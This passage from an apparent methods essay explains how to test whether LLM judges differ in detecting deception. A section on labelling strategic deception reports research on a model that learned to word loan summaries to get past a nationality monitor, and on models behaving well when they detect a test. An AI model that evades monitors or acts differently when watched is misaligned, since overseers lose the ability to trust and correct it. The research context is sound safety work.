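With two labels, the test reduces to McNemar's formula, but *b* now counts the turns to which only the first judge gives a particular label, and *c* counts those to which only the second does. On the original model's responses, the new prompt alone gave the label "deceptive" 18 times and the old prompt alone gave it 5 times (exact p = 0.011). This is good evidence that the prompts differ in how often they lead the judge to call a response deceptive. There is little evidence that they differ in accuracy, since one prompt alone was right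 on 15 turns and the other alone on 10 (p = 0.42).

With more labels, the test starts from the difference between the judges' totals for each label. In the constructed example, A's total minus B's is 33 for "truthful", 10 for "lie", −20 for "slip" and −23 for "unsupported". These differences always add up to zero, so one label is redundant and the evaluator drops it. The statistic is

chi-square = **d**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**d**

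where **d** lists the remaining differences. Each diagonal entry of the matrix **V** is the number of turns on which exactly one judge used that label. Each other entry is minus the number of turns on which one judge used the row's label and the other used the column's. With four labels, the statistic has three degrees of freedom.

Calculating it requires a table of A's labels against B's, which their two confusion matrices don't provide. But the matrices and the paired counts are enough to test slips alone. A labelled 10 turns as slips and B labelled 30. They share six correct slip labels and can share at most three false alarms, so A alone used the label on 1 to 4 turns and B alone on 21 to 24. The exact p is below 0.001 throughout that range, so B uses the label more often than A.

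Comparing how often two judges use each label does not show which judge is better or whether they are equally good. Suppose one judge labels all 20 slips correctly, while another calls every slip truthful and labels 20 truthful turns as slips. Their label totals are identical, so the Stuart–Maxwell test would show no difference between them.

Researchers also use McNemar's test to compare one judge's label rates under two conditions. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare the same scenarios with and without pressure on the model. Their judge, Kimi-K2.6, labelled 49.9% of the seven tested models' responses to active scenarios deceptive under neutral conditions and 68.5% under pressure, a highly significant difference. The test compares how often the judge gave the label in each condition, so its small p-value is not evidence that the labels are correct.

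## Testing precision, F1 and several labels at once

McNemar's test supports B's higher recall on designed slips, but it cannot show whether A's higher precision (0.70 against 0.47) is more than chance. The test compares judges on the same items, and recall is calculated over the same 20 slips for both. Precision is calculated over the turns each judge called slips, 10 for A and 30 for B. Only six to nine turns are in both sets, because the judges share six correct slip labels and at most three false alarms.

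Restricting the test to turns that both judges called slips doesn't work, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on each of those turns, so none are discordant. If the evaluator includes every turn that either judge called a slip, misses count as errors along with false alarms, and the test compares accuracy on the slip label rather than precision.

### Paired tests of precision

Medical researchers face the same problem when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients and compare the tests' positive predictive values, which is their name for precision. In 2000, Wendy Leisenring, Todd Alonzo and Margaret Pepe proposed a regression-based solution. For slips, the data would have 40 rows, one for each slip label that A or B gave. Each row records which judge gave the label and whether it matches the reference. The regression tests whether the match rate depends on the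 judge and accounts for correlation between rows from the same turn.

Kosinski (2012), in *A weighted generalized score statistic for comparison of predictive values*, introduced a weighted version of this kind of test. The unweighted version does not adequately control the rate of false positives, according to Jones (2023), in *Extending the Weighted Generalized Score Statistic for Comparison of Correlated Means*. The weighted statistic also has a fairly simple formula:

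chi-square = (*P*A − *P*B)² / [(*P*(1 − *P*) − 2*C*) × (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

*C* = [*s*(1 − *P*)² + *fP*²] / (*n*A + *n*B)

Here *P*A and *P*B are the two precisions, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of turns each judge gave the label, and *P* is the precision of all these labels together. *C* adjusts for the turns that both judges gave the label, of which *s* are correct and *f* are false alarms. The statistic has one degree of freedom.

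For slips, *P* is 21/40, or 0.525, and *s* is 6. The confusion matrices and paired counts do not determine *f*, the number of false alarms the judges share. If they share none, chi-square is 2.25 and p is 0.13; if they share three, chi-square is 2.91 and p is 0.09. A test that ignored the overlap would give a p of 0.20. A's higher precision on slips could therefore be due to chance.

To run the test, an evaluator needs to know three things about each turn: whether A gave the label, whether B gave it, and whether it is the reference label. These answers sort the turns into eight groups, whose sizes can't be worked out from two separate confusion matrices. University of Virginia Library's *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Binary Diagnostic Tests* nonetheless builds its paired data from two separate tables when it compares two predictors of lung infection in 11,960 patients with cystic fibrosis.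 Its code lists the positive results first in both columns, which assumes that every patient who was positive on the rarer predictor was also positive on the other. The tutorial's conclusion still holds, because p would be below 0.0001 even with no overlap. With only 10 and 30 slip labels, such an assumption could change the conclusion.

Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo (2024), in *Comparison of Predictive Values with Paired Samples*, simulated nine tests of whether two precisions are equal. Kosinski's test was the best overall and kept its error rate at or below 5%, while an older test's error rate reached 10%. But the simulations used prevalences of 35% and 65%, so they are limited evidence for a label with a prevalence of 2%. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests, also prefers Kosinski's test and describes an exact alternative as very conservative.

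Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo recommend adding 0.5 to each of the eight counts before computing a confidence interval. The interval for A's lead in slip precision then runs from −8 to 47 percentage points if the judges share no false alarms, and from −4 to 43 if they share three. An evaluator would need roughly 2,400 to 3,300 turns for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 23 points at these rates, according to the same paper's variance formula.

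### A permutation test for F1 and macro-F1

F1 depends on hits, misses and false alarms together, so it has no equally simple test. Yeh (2000) dealt with this in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* by shuffling outputs between the two systems. If the systems are interchangeable, an output that only one of them produced could just as easily have come from the other.

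Yeh's example compares two programs that look for grammatical relations in text. The test set contains 103 relations. Method I found 47 of them and reported 48 false ones, while method II found 25 and reported 14 false ones. Method I had the higher F1 (47.5% against 35.2%), but method II had the higher precision (64% against 49%). 86 outputs came from only one method. Yeh randomly reassigned these outputs between the methods 1,048,576 times. Method I's lead in F1 was at least as large as the observed lead in 14,794 of the shuffles, which gives a one-sided p of 0.014.

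Shuffling also changed the result for precision. A chi-square test that treated the two sets of outputs as independent gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. The two-sided shuffling test gave a p-value below 0.04 because it took account of the overlap between the two sets. Researchers still use shuffling tests. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), for example, applies one to the precision, recall and F1 of different ways of labelling medical text.

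When each turn has exactly one label, the evaluator should swap whole labels within turns. If A calls a turn a lie and B calls it a slip, reassigning those two outputs separately could leave one judge with both labels and the other with none. The test then has five steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the judges' scores. For macro-F1 this is 0.720 − 0.669, or 0.051 in B's favour.
2. Toss a coin for each turn. On heads, swap the two judges' labels, and on tails, leave them alone. The reference label stays where it is.
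3. Recalculate both scores and their difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 10,000 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which the difference is at least as far from zero as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

The result is a two-sided p-value. Adding one treats the real data as one more possible arrangement, so p is never zero. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps predictions on 900 Reddit posts in the same way, but sets a minimum p-value of 0.0001 instead.

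Each shuffle should recalculate the score from the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a shortcut that randomly reverses the sign of each item's score difference and averages the results. That works for accuracy, which is an average over turns, but not for F1, which can't be calculated by averaging a score for each turn.

When only one label is tested, we can work out all the shuffles exactly instead of sampling them. The results below are given as ranges because the number of shared false alarms is unknown.

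| Score | A | B | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip recall | 0.35 | 0.70 | Exact McNemar | 0.039 |
| Slip precision | 0.70 | 0.47 | Kosinski | 0.09–0.13 |
| Slip precision | 0.70 | 0.47 | Permutation | 0.05–0.09 |
| Slip F1 | 0.47 | 0.56 | Permutation | 0.48–0.49 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.669 | 0.720 | Permutation (approximate) | 0.2 |

B's higher F1 on slips could easily be due to chance. The p-value for macro-F1 is a normal approximation based on the confusion matrices and paired counts, because an exact shuffle test would require both judges' labels for every turn.

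The permutation test gives a lower p-value for precision than Kosinski's test because it tests a slightly different hypothesis. It assumes the judges are interchangeable in every way, including how often they say "slip". After shuffling, each judge has about 20 slip labels instead of A's 10 and B's 30, and precision varies less between two groups of equal size. A small p-value may therefore partly reflect B's more frequent use of the label. Kosinski's test is better for comparing precision alone.

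### The paired bootstrap

A permutation test estimates how often interchangeable judges would differ this much on these turns. A paired bootstrap estimates how large the difference might be in the population the turns come from. It resamples turns like the bootstrap for a single judge, but keeps both judges' labels for each turn and records the difference between their scores in each resample. For B's lead in macro-F1, a normal approximation to the 95% interval is about −0.02 to 0.13.

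*Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, shows how such an interval can change a conclusion. The classifier seemed to lead a rival, Sójka, on macro-F1, but only Baszta's thresholds had been tuned. The researchers then tuned both systems on the same 187 examples and tested them on 333 others. Baszta scored 0.712 and Sójka 0.782, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.263 to 0.046. They concluded that Baszta's lead did not hold in a matched comparison. One category, crime, applied to 322 of the 333 test examples, so both systems' macro-F1 depended heavily on a few examples of the other categories.

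An evaluator can also use the paired bootstrap to check that one judge is not much worse than another, which may be enough to justify choosing a cheaper one. *HydroJEV* (2026), which compares methods for telling cyber-attacks from faults in water networks, sets a margin of 0.03 in macro-F1 and counts the resamples in which a method falls short by at least that much. In the constructed example, the normal approximation implies that B would fall short of A by that margin in about 2% of resamples. This is fairly good evidence that B's macro-F1 isn't more than 0.03 below A's, though the evidence that it is higher is weak.

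HydroJEV resamples each class separately, so each class has the same number of examples in every resample. This prevents resamples without any slips, but it leaves out the uncertainty from variation in the number of slips.

### Keeping conversations together

All these tests treat turns as independent, and Yeh left dependence between test items for future work. If B misreads one interrogation and gets six turns wrong that A gets right, a turn-by-turn test counts six pieces of evidence for A instead of one. If the difference between the judges has the same design effect as accuracy in the earlier example (1.9), a test with a 5% threshold would find a difference between equally good judges roughly 15% of the time.

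The remedy is to treat each interrogation, rather than each turn, as the unit. In a permutation test, the evaluator tosses one coin per interrogation and, on heads, swaps the two judges' labels on all ten turns. For a confidence interval, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole interrogations, and keep both judges' labels with each one.

For accuracy or recall, there is also a clustered version of McNemar's test, which Valerie Durkalski and colleagues developed. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it to compare patients' answers with those of their relatives, because each pair of people answered several questions. For conversation *k*, let *b*ₖ be the number of turns that only A gets right, *c*ₖ the number that only B gets right, and *n*ₖ the number of turns. Then

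*d*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ) / *n*ₖ

chi-square = (Σ*d*ₖ)² / Σ*d*ₖ²

with one degree of freedom. When all conversations have the same length, *n*ₖ cancels out. The constructed example does not specify how its 83 discordant turns are distributed over the 100 interrogations, and the result depends heavily on this.

| Distribution of the discordant turns | Chi-square | p |
|---|---|---|
| No interrogation has more than one | 2.04 | 0.15 |
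| A's 48 fall in 12 interrogations of four each, and B's 35 in seven of five each | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 35 interrogations have one for each judge, and 13 have one for A only | 13.0 | 0.0003 |

When no interrogation has more than one discordant turn, the result matches the ordinary test. Clustering usually weakens the evidence, as in the middle row. In the last row it strengthens the evidence, because the judges' advantages cancel out within most interrogations and the remaining interrogations all favour A. A turn-by-turn test would not detect that consistency.

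Clustering matters most when the evidence comes from few conversations. B alone is right on eight slips and A alone on one. If B's eight came from two interrogations, four from each, and A's one came from a third, the test would have only three independent units instead of nine. The exact p would rise from 0.039 to 0.50, and no result from three interrogations could give a two-sided p below 0.25.

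The same limit applies to any test on only a few units. Long Live Fine-Tuning also compares models by their macro-F1 on five separate parts of the data, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs, the smallest possible exact two-sided p is 0.0625, even if one model scores higher on every part.

The interval and the p-value should use the same unit. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), which evaluates how well language models extract product attributes, resamples whole products for its intervals but swaps single predictions in its permutation test. If a model tends to get several attributes of the same product wrong, only the intervals account for this.

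### Correcting for several labels

If an evaluator tests four labels at a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 18.5% when the judges have equal recall on every label and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match.

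| Reference label | Exact p | Multiplier | Exact p after Holm | Mid-p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Unsupported fact | 0.004 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Designed slip | 0.039 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Lie | 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.096 |

The differences in recall on truthful turns and unsupported facts remain significant with either test. For slips, the corrected p-value is 0.078 with the exact test and 0.043 with the mid-p test, so the choice of test determines whether the difference is significant. There is a reasonable case for mid-p, because Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test's real error rate barely exceeded 3% even with 100 pairs, and Holm's correction makes it more cautious still. But the evaluator has to make that case before seeing the results, so that the choice of test can't be based on the conclusion it gives.

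The choice of labels matters just as much. If the evaluator had named slips and unsupported facts as the two main labels, the adjusted p-value for slips under Holm's correction would have been 0.039. HydroJEV applies the correction within a primary family of tests, so less important comparisons don't raise the adjusted p-values of the main ones. An evaluator should therefore write down the main labels, the scores to compare and the version of the test before running either judge. Testing precision, recall and F1 on four labels would make 12 tests, and Holm's correction would multiply the smallest p-value by 12.

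Roldán-Nofuentes recommends first testing whether two diagnostic tests differ in positive or negative predictive value, and testing each value separately, with Holm's correction, only if they do. In an example from Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo, the overall test gives a p-value of 0.12, while the separate test of negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, gives 0.040. An evaluator following the procedure would stop after the overall test and report no difference. Skipping the overall test and applying Holm's correction to the two separate tests would lead to the same decision, since the correction doubles 0.040 to 0.080.

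One objection to correcting for multiple tests is that each label may be a separate question. A game designer who needs a judge to detect slips will make the same decision whatever the results for lies, so it seems odd that testing lies should weaken the evidence about slips. Correction also makes real differences harder to detect, which is a problem when a label has only 20 examples.

This objection is convincing when the evaluator stated each question in advance and will act on each answer separately. It does not apply when the evaluator tests four labels and puts the significant one in the headline, because that selection creates the problem Holm's correction addresses. In both cases, readers need the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests. For a small exploratory test, the evaluator can also treat the p-values as descriptive rather than confirmatory. *Atopic outcomes in children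 with Down syndrome* does this in a pilot study that runs exact McNemar tests on several outcomes.

### Comparing three or more judges

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to several judges on the same turns. Let *k* be the number of judges, *G*ⱼ the number of turns that judge *j* gets right, and *L*ᵢ the number of judges who get turn *i* right:

Q = (*k* − 1) × [*k*Σ*G*ⱼ² − (Σ*G*ⱼ)²] / (*k*Σ*L*ᵢ − Σ*L*ᵢ²)

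If the judges are equally accurate, Q roughly follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Turns that all the judges get right, or all get wrong, add nothing to the denominator. With two judges, Q equals McNemar's chi-square.

Liu and colleagues compared three judges on 100 responses, and the judges got 94, 89 and 88 right. For these scores, Cochran's Q equals 62 divided by the number of responses on which some judges were right and others wrong. That number could be anywhere from 6 to 29, so p could be below 0.01 or as high as 0.34.

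A significant Q shows only that the judges are not all equally accurate. To find out which ones differ, the evaluator runs McNemar's test on each pair and applies Holm's correction. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses this combination for five language models that answered the same 100 orthodontic questions. Five models make ten pairs, so the smallest uncorrected p-value must be at most 0.005 to be significant. The exact test needs at least nine discordant items to reach that, even if all of them favour the same model.

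No pair of Liu and colleagues' three judges could have an exact p-value below 0.031, however their errors overlapped. Holm's correction for three pairs raises that minimum to 0.094, so no pair could differ significantly on the exact test.

### Reporting the winner's score

When several judges take the same test, the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose three judges each have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors. On 100 turns, the best of them will score about 92.5% on average. With ten judges, the best will average between 94% and 95%. The top score is inflated less when judges make many of the same errors, because their scores then differ less by chance.

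For rare labels, the bias can be much larger. If three judges each find 60% of slips in the long run, the highest of their scores on a test with 20 slips will average about 69%. With ten such judges, it will average about 77%. An evaluator who tries ten prompts or thresholds with one model and reports the best score creates the same bias.

The simplest solution is to choose the judge on one set of conversations and report its score on another, as Baszta's researchers did when they tuned thresholds on one set and tested on the other. The evaluator should split the data by whole interrogation so that turns from the same interrogation don't appear in both sets. With only 20 slips, an even split leaves about ten in each set, which is too few to choose a judge reliably or estimate its score precisely.

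A bootstrap makes fuller use of the data. In each resample, the evaluator picks the judge that does best on the interrogations drawn and scores it on those left out, about 37% of the total. The average of these scores estimates how well a judge chosen this way will do on new interrogations. Some of the left-out sets will contain very few slips, so the evaluator should add up the slip counts over all resamples before calculating recall.

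## Errors in the reference labels

The scores so far are accurate only if the reference labels are correct. Some reference labels are usually wrong, and even a small error rate can distort the scores for a rare label. Suppose annotators relabel the 1,000 constructed turns. They recognise all 20 designed slips, but they also mark 1% of the 980 other turns as slips. This adds about 10 false slips, for a total of 30 in their reference. A perfect judge labels only the 20 real ones as slips, so its measured recall is 20/30, or 0.67, although its measured accuracy is still 99%.

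The table applies the same error to one label at a time. In each row, the annotators give the label to every turn that should have it and to 1% of the turns that shouldn't.

| Label | Real support | Turns wrongly added | Recall of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 800 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Lie | 140 | 8.6 | 0.94 |
| Unsupported fact | 40 | 9.6 | 0.81 |
| Designed slip | 20 | 9.8 | 0.67 |

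The rarer the label, the more turns can wrongly receive it, and the fewer real examples there are to outweigh those errors. Missing real examples does less harm. If the annotators overlooked two of the 20 slips, a perfect judge's precision would fall only to 0.90.

Errors like these don't always distort a comparison between judges. If A and B both call the 10 false slips truthful, A's recall falls from 0.35 to 0.23 and B's from 0.70 to 0.47. B still finds twice as many slips as A, and the paired test of recall gives the same p-value, because both judges count as wrong on every added turn.

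### Can anyone label strategic deception with confidence?

Careful annotators can avoid many mistakes about what a scripted character knows. Labels for a model's own deception may have a deeper problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. All three work at Google DeepMind. By strategic deception they mean that an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their argument has four premises:

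1. To validate a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. Such a label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and a plan and a learned reflex can produce the same output.
3. Many existing examples come from prompts that give the model a deceptive role, and a model that plays the role may have no intent to deceive.
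4. A prompt can change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may be sincere.

Researchers need such confident labels if the detector has to catch a capable model that schemes against its developers, because that model might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. They can be less confident about labels for other faults. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure flattery by its outward signs and reduce it through training, without deciding whether the model meant to deceive. A judge of scripted interrogations doesn't need labels of the model's intent either, since its labels describe what a character knows.

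It is hard to tell whether a model is following a plan or a reflex, especially if the model was narrowly trained. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit, and Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely.

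They also describe how to find out, by changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the deception changes too. Suppose a suspect drops his alibi when he hears that a camera filmed the street, but keeps it when he hears that the camera was broken. He is adapting to what the detective believes, which a simple reflex would not explain. Such experiments can justify a label, but each label takes several runs, whereas an ordinary annotator needs only one reading.

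Role-play is harder to label. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a model plays a drug company's media specialist. The model is instructed to focus on a packaging defect instead of possible contamination, and it tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. The character is lying, but it is unclear whether the model is. This distinction makes sense only if the model has a point of view apart from its roles. If its usual assistant persona is just the role it plays most often, "only role-play" may not be a meaningful excuse.

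To check for changed beliefs, researchers can ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. This should work well for simple facts, such as whether a court convicted someone. But the neutral answer shows only what the model believes in that setting, so if the media-specialist prompt changes the belief, the two answers will differ even though the model isn't lying. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't solve the problem, because a sincere speaker would also repeat the claim.

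The usual response is to label something easier, such as statements that contradict a script, the earlier context or the model's own stated belief. These labels are a suitable reference for testing whether a judge can find such statements, but they do not show whether it would recognise a model that deceives in pursuit of its own goals. Smith and colleagues consider this approach valuable but insufficient on its own.

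Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to detect half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful response, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Such poor transfer between lies that are fairly easy to label gives some reason to doubt that a detector will transfer to strategic deception. The training method may be responsible, though, because the much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning.

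### Belief checks, expert labels and game records

Hopkins and colleagues' dataset, released through Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, contains about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. The original labels relied on signals from the experiment, such as whether a model's answer moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, and this method counted every random move towards the user as sycophancy.

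The researchers therefore gave GPT-5 the correct answers and had it relabel the candidates. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours text presented as its own, 46% changed.

These figures show only how often two methods disagreed, not how often either was wrong. There is little human evidence about which method was right. One annotator labelled 65 examples from seven categories, and the published percentages imply that GPT-5 agreed on 53 of them, or 82% (95% interval 70% to 89%). The researchers chose GPT-5 based on this comparison, so the figure is probably a little too high. The seven categories leave out self-sycophancy, where the labels were least stable. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

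Under their rubric, the judge should also prefer "not lie" for a claim that nothing supports or contradicts. Many of the unsupported facts in the constructed example would fall under that rule, so these labels could not serve as a reference for that category.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, relied on human experts instead. DECOR is a judge that splits a prompt's information into single facts, scores how far a response omits, distorts, sidesteps or obscures each one, and combines the scores into one index. To test it, two experts in deception research independently labelled DeepSeek-R1's responses to 600 scenarios as deceptive or not. They agreed on 91.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.836, but agreement varied by domain.

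| Domain (120 responses each) | Experts' agreement | Kappa | DECOR's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 96.7% | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| Healthcare | 95.8% | 0.913 | 0.989 |
| Social interactions | 94.2% | 0.877 | 0.958 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.868 | 0.913 |
| Education | 78.3% | 0.554 | 0.891 |

Education accounts for 26 of the 49 disagreements. Cai and colleagues explain that it is hard to distinguish strategic vagueness from a teacher's simplification. DECOR's AUROC is also lowest in this domain, but the scores don't show whether this is because DECOR handles such cases badly or because the labels are least reliable there.

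The experts settled their disagreements through discussion. This produces a single label for each response, but borderline cases remain unclear, and the more confident expert may prevail. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, DECOR's AUROC on responses is 0.935 and the next-best method's is 0.931, so different decisions on some of the 49 disputed responses could reverse their order. The experts also labelled the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before each response. DECOR's lead on that reasoning, 0.920 to 0.875, is much less likely to be reversed.

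Nearly half of the 600 responses are deceptive, so this dataset also avoids the problem of rare labels. If two experts disagreed on 8% of turns in a dialogue where 2% are slips, there would be four times as many disputed turns as slips.

A game record seems to remove the need for such judgements. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of people playing *One Night Ultimate Werewolf* and noted by hand what each player secretly did during the night phase. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the transcripts, roles, actions and rules to label 2,360 utterances as true, false or neutral, according to what the speaker knew at that moment. "Neutral" covers guesses, opinions, questions and anything else that the speaker's knowledge neither confirms nor rules out.

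The record shows who the werewolf is, but the model still has to interpret what the speaker claims in each utterance. For one of the two sets of recordings, people checked and revised a random 20% of the labels and agreed with 96.6% of them. Because 84.5% of the utterances in that set are neutral, agreement could be this high even if the other labels were much less accurate.

The published accuracies are consistent with a checked sample in which 45 statements were labelled "true" or "false" before the corrections and 43 after. The checkers changed about five or six labels in total. If all of these were originally "true" or "false", roughly one in eight of the "true" and "false" labels, which matter most, was wrong.

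Kang and colleagues rescored two models against the corrected labels. Accuracy did not change for either, but correcting a handful of labels lowered the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.561 to 0.510. Their conclusion that the benchmark is robust is therefore fair for accuracy, but not for macro-F1. The check also left out the other set of recordings, where more experienced players lied about their identity more than twice as often.

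### Shared errors and agreement between judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the 12 models that Kang and colleagues tested as judges. A model that both drafts the reference and is tested as a judge can gain an unfair advantage, because if it misreads a turn the same way both times, the evaluator counts the mistake as correct. A closely related model can benefit in the same way.

In the constructed example, suppose the 10 false slips in the annotators' reference are the 10 truthful turns that B calls slips. This could happen if a model similar to B drafted the labels and people approved them. B would then match 24 of the 30 reference slips, and 24 of its 30 slip labels would count as correct. Its F1 would rise from 0.56 to 0.80. A perfect judge would also score 0.80, because it would find the 20 real slips but be marked as missing the 10 false ones. The exact p-value for B's lead over A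 in recall would fall from 0.039 to below 0.001. A larger test with the same labeling errors would only make the result look more convincing.

Kang and colleagues' results show no obvious lead of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the labels, had macro-F1 scores of 0.442 and 0.494 on the two sets, while GPT-4o scored 0.512 and 0.542. Gemini was given the roles and night actions when labelling but not when judging, which probably made its errors in the two tasks less alike. It may still have gained a smaller advantage.

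If a model drafted the reference labels, the safest solution is to leave it and closely related models out of the comparison. Otherwise, annotators should label a sample without seeing the draft labels, because people who review a draft may accept its plausible mistakes.

Because judges can share errors, their agreement also doesn't show that they are accurate. A and B are both wrong on 53 turns, and they count as agreeing whenever they give the same wrong label. An evaluator who labels only the turns where two judges disagree will miss these shared errors, and the agreement between models in *Confidently Deceptive* could include them too.

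In Hopkins and colleagues' data, close agreement among models was a poor guide to what a person would decide. Five models judged whether another model had lied in games, and each agreed with the majority vote of the five on 95% to 100% of examples. Each model's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises these figures. In a comparison with the human annotator, apparently on different examples, the majority vote matched the human on only 6 of 10 (95% interval 31% to 83%), though the human may have been wrong in some cases.

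### The Alternative Annotator Test

Since even experts disagree, a judge doesn't have to match every human label to be useful. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge represents a group of annotators as well as a member of that group does. Their test requires no reference labels:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the judge labels the same items.
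2. The evaluator sets one annotator aside. For each item, the evaluator calculates what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the annotator set aside.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
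4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate exceeds the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance lets a judge pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, because a model costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The four models in this analysis passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05.

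The t-test needs at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100, although an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of them about deception. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some type of prompt. The results depended heavily on the task. For images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on features related to colour but did poorly on those related to shape.

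The test gives no useful information about a label with 20 turns. It normally combines all labels, so errors on a rare one barely affect the result. Suppose three annotators label every constructed turn correctly, and a judge does too, except that it calls every slip a lie. The judge does at least as well as each annotator on 98% of turns, and each annotator does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The gap of 2 percentage points is far below even an allowance of 0.1 (10 percentage points), so the judge passes easily despite never identifying a slip.

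Calderon and colleagues found a real case of this kind in SummEval, a dataset of ratings of summaries. Annotators gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 was the only model that used the top score about as often, and it passed on that aspect. On average, it did at least as well as an annotator on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for other models. Yet the correlation between its scores and the human scores, over all aspects of the summaries, was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues argue that their method captures a real similarity that correlation misses. They also propose reweighting items when labels are imbalanced, but reweighting 20 slips adds no evidence about them.

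Testing only the 20 slips does not work either, because 20 is below the minimum. Suppose a judge is as good as one annotator, doing better on three slips and worse on three others. With an allowance of 0.2, the t-test gives a one-sided p of about 0.06 even before any correction, so the judge doesn't beat that annotator. A test on slips alone would also ignore false alarms, so a judge that called every turn a slip would look perfect. Three annotators would each have to label about 5,000 turns to collect 100 slips at a prevalence of 2%.

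*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that works with several annotators. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

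The correction for chance makes this version more sensitive to rare labels. If the annotators' alpha on the constructed turns were 0.8, the test would allow alpha to fall by 0.02. A judge that never used the slip label but otherwise labelled turns like a typical annotator would lower alpha by about 0.04, so it would fail on a large enough sample. But 100 random turns contain only two slips on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. The result also combines all labels, so a failure would not show that slips were the cause.

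With either version, a judge can pass by repeating the annotators' mistakes. This matters for deception because people often misjudge it, as the players of *RogueAI* did.

### Remedies and their assumptions

An evaluator can reduce label errors or show how much they matter, but each remedy depends on an assumption.

| Remedy | Assumption | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts adjudicate doubtful turns | The experts can determine the right label | Wrong labels that nobody questioned |
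| Annotators may answer "uncertain" | They recognise when the evidence is insufficient | Confident mistakes |
| The evaluator reports scores under each annotator | Each annotator's labels are a reasonable reference | Mistakes that the annotators share |
| A statistical model estimates the hidden true label | Annotators' errors are independent for a given true label | Shared mistakes, which the model takes for the truth |

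Adjudication is an especially efficient way to remove false examples of a rare label. Experts who reread only the 30 turns marked as slips could remove all 10 false ones and restore the perfect judge's recall to 1.0. To find slips that the annotators missed, they would also have to check a random sample of the other 970 turns. They shouldn't recheck only the turns where one judge disagrees with the reference, because the corrections could then raise that judge's accuracy but never lower it.

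Labeling a turn "uncertain" avoids forcing a decision, but leaving uncertain turns out of the scores can make a judge look better. Suppose experts find 4 of the 20 slips uncertain, and judge B called one of those four a slip. B's recall is 14/20, or 0.70, with the uncertain turns and 13/16, or 0.81, without them. The evaluator should report both figures and the number of uncertain turns.

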